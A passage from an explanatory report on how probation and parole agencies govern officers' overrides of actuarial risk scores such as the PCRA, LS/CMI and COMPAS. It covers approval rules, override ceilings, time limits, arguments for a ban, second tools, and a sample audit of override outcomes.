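Federal officers do respond to other policies. Federal Probation's *Exploring Risk of Violence* (2016) describes how the federal system trained every supervision officer to concentrate on higher-risk people and dropped some required tasks for low-risk ones. In the District of South Dakota, the time between contacts with low-risk people rose by more than 250% from 2009 to 2016, while for high-risk people it fell by about a quarter. That policy saved officers work on people who probably didn't worry them much, whereas an approval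 rule adds paperwork for people who do worry them, so officers have more reason to persist with the override.

The rule on sex offences changed after the period covered by the 2020 study's data. Officers previously started people convicted of these offences at the highest supervision level, but must now complete a thorough background investigation before assigning a level. Cohen and colleagues link the change to research on the PCRA's accuracy for this group and to evidence that many of its members have lower arrest rates than others under supervision.

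The new order could prevent many mistakes, because nobody has to remember to lower a level that should not have been raised. But an officer could still move nearly everyone to the highest level after finishing the investigation. Cohen and colleagues left it to later studies to determine whether officers' overrides had changed.

The violence assessment that the federal system added to the PCRA covers a reason officers often gave for overrides. Its designers compared rearrest rates across combinations of its three categories and the four PCRA levels. The table lists the rearrest rate for any crime first, then the rate for violent crime. The designers gave no rates for the blank combinations.

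| PCRA level | Violence category 1 | Violence category 2 | Violence category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9%, 1% | 5%, 0% | – |
| Low/moderate | 23%, 2% | 29%, 8% | 42%, 16% |
| Moderate | – | 43%, 11% | 54%, 21% |
| High | – | – | 53%, 24% |

Among people who scored low/moderate on the PCRA, the violent rearrest rate rose from 2% in the lowest violence category to 16% in the highest. The designers therefore suggested supervising low/moderate scorers in category 3 at the same level as moderate scorers in category 2. Officers who once needed an override to supervise someone with a violent record more closely might now get the same result from that person's scores. Together, the PCRA and the violence assessment had an AUC of about 0.80 for violent rearrest.

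The designers grouped the combinations into five colour bands, with red at the top, but left each district to set its own standards. The term "red band" still appeared in Federal Probation research in 2024. Override rates since these changes are hard to find, so it is unclear whether a better measure of violence led officers to request fewer overrides.

### Named categories, written reasons and approval

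State of Oregon's *Oregon Administrative Rules* set out a longer list of acceptable grounds. The officer picks one category on the override screen and adds a comment or reason. The categories include:

- the result of a second assessment, such as the LS/CMI or the ODARA, a tool for domestic assault
- a formal designation as a sexually violent dangerous offender
- a written agency policy
- a status that makes the person unavailable, such as being in custody, on the run or in hospital

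The state doesn't require a supervisor's approval, though counties can. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, the original level comes from a short screening tool, and people who screen as medium or high then get a full LS/CMI. An officer with only a bad feeling about someone would have to support it with another assessment or a written policy.

A list of override categories can still make predictions worse if the categories are poorly chosen. The federal sex offence policy was a named category with a supervisor's approval, yet it harmed prediction more than officers' own discretion did. An Oregon county could do the same through a written policy. Before adopting a category, an agency should check whether people in it reoffend more than others with the same score, and by enough to justify the new risk level.

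Some rules barely restrict the reasons for an override. The *Adult Risk Needs Assessment and Reassessment Packet* (2021) from Orange County Probation Department in California tells staff to place "substantial and primary reliance" on the instrument, but to use the override process when they or a supervisor judge that the instrument doesn't reflect the supervision required. Almost any officer who wants an override could meet that test. The county also requires overrides to a higher level for certain offences and types of people.

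Federal officers had to give written reasons for overrides, but they still cited drug problems and criminal records that the PCRA had already scored. A more useful form would have the officer state which item is wrong, how many points the person received for it and what the officer knows that the points don't reflect. Dale's officer could easily do this for his threat to find a witness, but she would find it harder to explain why his drug problem deserved five points instead of one.

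One weakness of requiring a supervisor's approval is that the supervisor has much the same reason for caution as the officer. If she refuses to raise a man's risk level and he later attacks someone, she may share the blame.

Adding more senior people may not help either. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, describes a study of 441 people released from Minnesota prisons in 2012. A committee including a prison warden, a police officer, a treatment specialist, a caseworker and a victim services professional set their risk levels after seeing actuarial results and other information. Levels from the actuarial tool alone were strongly related to new arrests for sexual offences, but the committee's levels were related weakly or not at all. The committee set every level itself instead of reviewing override requests, so its role is only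 loosely comparable to a supervisor's.

### New York's rule for its parole board

When New York's parole board departs from a COMPAS risk score to deny someone release, it must name the scale and give a reason specific to that person, under *Parole release decision-making* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations. Another section of the regulations requires the board to explain any denial in writing within two weeks, in detail and without relying on bare conclusions. The board must also set a date to reconsider the case within 24 months.

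A board that departs from a scale may have to explain itself if it denies release to a man with low scores, but not if it releases a man with high ones. The rule therefore puts pressure on boards to release people, whereas officials usually face pressure to err on the side of caution.

People have gone to court to enforce the rule. A man whom the board denied release in January 2019 asked a New York judge, Madden, to make the board either release him or identify every COMPAS scale it had departed from and give its reasons. A woman denied release in July 2022 filed a similar petition in the New York courts.

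Another man, who had served about 21 years, argued before the New York courts (2024) that the board had relied only on his crimes and never said whether it was departing from his low scores. His complaint points to a possible gap in the rule. A board could accept that a man is unlikely to reoffend, deny release because his crime was so serious, and argue that it had nothing to explain under this rule because it hadn't departed from any scale. It would still have to give him detailed reasons for the denial.

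The court cases show that people can challenge a missing explanation, so the rule has more force than a form that only a supervisor reads. It isn't clear from the cases whether the board now departs from low scores less often.

### Ceilings on the override rate

The best-known ceiling on overrides is the 10% in the LS/CMI manual, which also instructs staff to record a rationale, according to MHS. Cohen and colleagues also cite guidance that suggests 2% to 3%. In Minnesota's draft policies, exceeding the ceiling triggers further investigation. The *MN RNA Policy Draft* (2024) set the ceiling at 20% of cases, and a later version, the *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy (Draft)*, lowered it to 10%.

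Cohen and colleagues found only suggested override rates, with no calculation of the best one, and called for research to produce it. The best rate would depend on how often the score misses something important and how well staff spot it. In an agency that supervises 1,000 people, a 10% ceiling allows 100 overrides. If 20 people were genuine exceptions, staff could override all 20 scores correctly and still make 80 mistaken overrides. If 150 people were genuine exceptions, the ceiling would block at least 50 good overrides.

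Two agencies with the same ceiling could also allow very different amounts of discretion, depending on which changes they count as overrides. The federal sex offence policy alone changed 4.8% of levels, nearly half of a 10% allowance. Oregon's categories include people in custody or hospital, whose levels may change without anyone disagreeing with their scores.

There is little evidence that ceilings on overrides work. According to Helmus, the agency in Guay and Parent's Quebec study trained staff on the research and asked them to override in no more than about 5% of cases. Staff overrode 6.5%, compared with the 15.4% that Orton and colleagues found in Ontario with a closely related tool. Training and the low target may have helped keep the rate down in Quebec, though the two provinces could differ for other reasons. But the Quebec overrides still reduced accuracy, so limiting their number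 didn't ensure that staff chose the right cases.

A ceiling on overrides is probably more useful as a reason to review case files than as a fixed quota. An office that used up its quota by October might have to refuse a well-founded request in November. Staff could also stay under the quota by altering scores.

### Limits on distance and time

The LS/CMI guide limits only downward overrides, but the federal results suggest that limiting upward ones would do more good. Officers using their own discretion moved about 3,100 people up by two or three levels, and the people moved furthest were no riskier than their original levels indicated.

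It is possible to estimate what would have happened if each of these people had moved only one level, assuming that arrests stayed the same:

| AUC | Original levels | Actual discretionary overrides | Same overrides, one level at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with discretionary overrides | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Whole federal caseload, estimated | 0.714 | 0.708 | 0.711 |

The limit would have roughly halved the loss across the caseload without refusing anyone an override. The overrides would still have been wrong, since low scorers whom officers moved up one level were closer in risk to the low group than to the group they were moved into. An agency would also need an exception for rare emergencies, such as a credible threat to kill someone.

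Time limits on overrides matter because people's risk levels change. The 2016 issue of Federal Probation summarises research in which many people who started at the highest federal risk levels had moved to a lower one by their second assessment. Minnesota's later draft requires a new assessment at least once a year for medium- and high-risk people, and whenever significant new information arises. But a new score may make little difference if an earlier override stays in place.

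Telling staff to review a level later is a weak safeguard, as the missed deadlines in Canada's federal prisons show. An expiry date on overrides would work better, because the person would return to the scored level unless the officer justified the override again.

The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *Special Supervision Programs* (2024) requires staff to supervise people on parole at medium level or higher while they live in a community corrections centre, a type of halfway house. The requirement ends when they leave, so no one has to decide later whether it is still justified.

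### The case for a ban

Helmus, who studies the Static-99R, an actuarial tool for men who have committed sexual offences, argues that professionals should not override scores "under any circumstances". One reason is that they rarely agree on when to do so. Helmus cites a 2007 study in which assessors' override decisions had an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When two assessors disagree about whether a man needs an override, at least one of them is wrong.

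Another reason is that a fact can matter a lot on its own and still add little to a score. Men convicted of sexual offences commonly have more victims than convictions, so this doesn't set a man apart from those on whom researchers tested the tool, though assessors often tell Helmus that it means the tool underestimates his risk. Researchers developing a related tool, the Static-2002R, also found that the number of offences at a man's most recent sentencing didn't predict new sexual offences. The number of separate times courts had sentenced him was a better predictor, perhaps because it shows that he kept offending after getting caught.

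Helmus would keep a role for professional judgment. A professional still has to decide whether the tool suits the person and what to do with the result. If a man announces that he plans to reoffend, or has a severe mobility impairment, the professional can consider that in the overall conclusion. Helmus would keep that judgment separate from the actuarial result and use it sparingly.

The evidence for banning upward overrides is stronger than the evidence for banning downward ones. Helmus notes that downward overrides may have had some merit in Wormith and colleagues' Ontario research, although there were too few to draw a firm conclusion. A complete ban would also block the few overrides that correct an obvious mistake.

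Cohen and colleagues oppose a ban on overrides because officers might respond by altering scores, adding supervision unofficially, or no longer taking the PCRA seriously. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments make the last of these plausible, though a narrow power to override might be enough to prevent it.

LaForest-Tucker found no sign that staff altered scores in Pennsylvania, where the LSI-R score almost always decided the level of supervision, so the worry about this may be overstated. But people convicted of sex offences or domestic violence went to maximum supervision whatever their score, so staff may have had less reason to alter scores in the cases that worried them most.

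### Using a second tool

If a general tool misses a particular kind of risk, staff can use a specialised one. Minnesota's drafts call these "trailer tools" and let staff cite the results to justify overriding the LS/CMI. The results then have to support the officer's concern, and someone else can check them by repeating the assessment.

Adding a second tool can improve prediction, but usually not by much. The Static-99R mostly covers a man's history, while the STABLE-2007 covers risk factors that can change, and Helmus reports that using both predicts slightly better than using either alone. Other tools help with timing. In one federal district, officers regularly scored red band cases on the DRAOR, which tracks short-term changes in risk. Those scores, combined with updated PCRA scores, helped predict who would have a new arrest or charge in the next month. An officer could use this result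 to step in for a few weeks instead of raising someone's supervision level for a year.

An agency that uses two risk tools has to decide in advance how to combine their results. Always using the higher result means that more low-risk people are wrongly rated as high. If each tool wrongly rates 10% of low-risk people as high, and the tools' errors are unrelated, 19% of low-risk people will get at least one high rating. Averaging may work better when both tools are equally good, although Helmus says that researchers haven't settled on a method. The federal matrix avoids the problem by basing supervision on the arrest rates for each combination of results.

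A second tool also has to suit the person. For example, Helmus knew of no validated actuarial tool for women who had committed sexual offences, so professional judgment was the best available way to assess their risk of sexual reoffending.

### Changing the supervision instead of the level

Many overrides would be unnecessary if officers could change a person's supervision without changing the risk level. Dale has threatened a witness, so his officer could add weekly meetings for two months while still recording him as low risk. If he had a drug problem, she could refer him to treatment. MHS recommends this approach, arguing that staff should treat a problem instead of raising the score because of it.

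The designers of the federal matrix also separated supervision into monitoring, restrictions and interventions, so that an officer can consider which of these would help. A man with a drug problem may need treatment but no curfew, while a man under a court order to wear a location monitor may only need an officer to check his movements. The agency could count the hours spent checking towards the officer's workload without changing the man's supervision level.

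This would keep the risk records accurate, but it wouldn't stop oversupervision, because an officer who couldn't raise a level could add enough meetings to have the same effect. The agency should therefore record the extra supervision, the reason for it and its end date, and count it alongside overrides.

### An audit an agency could run

An agency can check its overrides with records it probably already has: original risk level, adjusted level, reason, date, basic personal details and later arrests. Suppose it assessed 4,000 people two years ago, and 2,000 scored low, 1,400 medium and 600 high.

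**Counting overrides by direction and original level can reveal an imbalance that the overall rate hides.** Staff changed 400 levels, a rate of 10%. They raised 360 and lowered 40. They raised 10.6% of the people they could have moved up and lowered 2% of those they could have moved down. This imbalance should cause concern even though the overall rate is within the ceiling.

**Agencies should compare override rates between groups with the same original risk level.** If staff raised 120 of 1,200 low scorers in group A (10%) and 120 of 800 in group B (15%), the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The agency should check whether offence type explains it and then read files from both groups. MHS reports a real gap of this kind in Parent and colleagues' Quebec study, where Black young people were more likely than white young people to have their levels raised.

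An agency can compare reoffending with the break-even rate. In a hypothetical example, among people without overrides, 8% of those rated low risk, 20% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated high were arrested within two years. The break-even rates are the midpoints, which are 14% between low and medium and 30% between medium and high.

| Override | People | Arrested | Break-even rate | Result |
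|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 240 | 24 (10%) | 14% | Probably too high |
| Medium to high | 120 | 39 (32.5%) | 30% | Too close to tell |
| Medium to low | 30 | 3 (10%) | 14% | Promising, but few people |
| High to medium | 10 | 3 (30%) | 30% | Too few people |

The people whom staff raised from low to medium were slightly riskier than other low scorers, but not risky enough to belong at medium. Closer supervision could have prevented some arrests, but it would have had to prevent nearly 30% of them for the group's arrest rate without it to have been 14%.

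The agency can also break the results down by reason. Suppose staff cited drug problems for 100 of those 240 people, and 7 of the 100 were arrested, compared with 17 of the other 140 (about 12%). The agency could stop accepting drug problems as a reason unless the officer identified something the score had missed, and look more closely at the remaining cases before changing any other rule.

A manager could test whether staff agree on overrides by taking 50 files, half of them with overrides, removing the final levels and asking a second officer to decide each case. If the second officer overrode only 8 of the 25 cases that had originally been overridden, the decision depended heavily on which officer handled the case.

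The agency should list every override whose original reason no longer applies, such as one made because someone was "new to supervision" when that person is now in a second year. It should also start recording the requests that supervisors refuse. The people in those cases keep their original levels, so their later arrests would help show whether the officers were right to worry.
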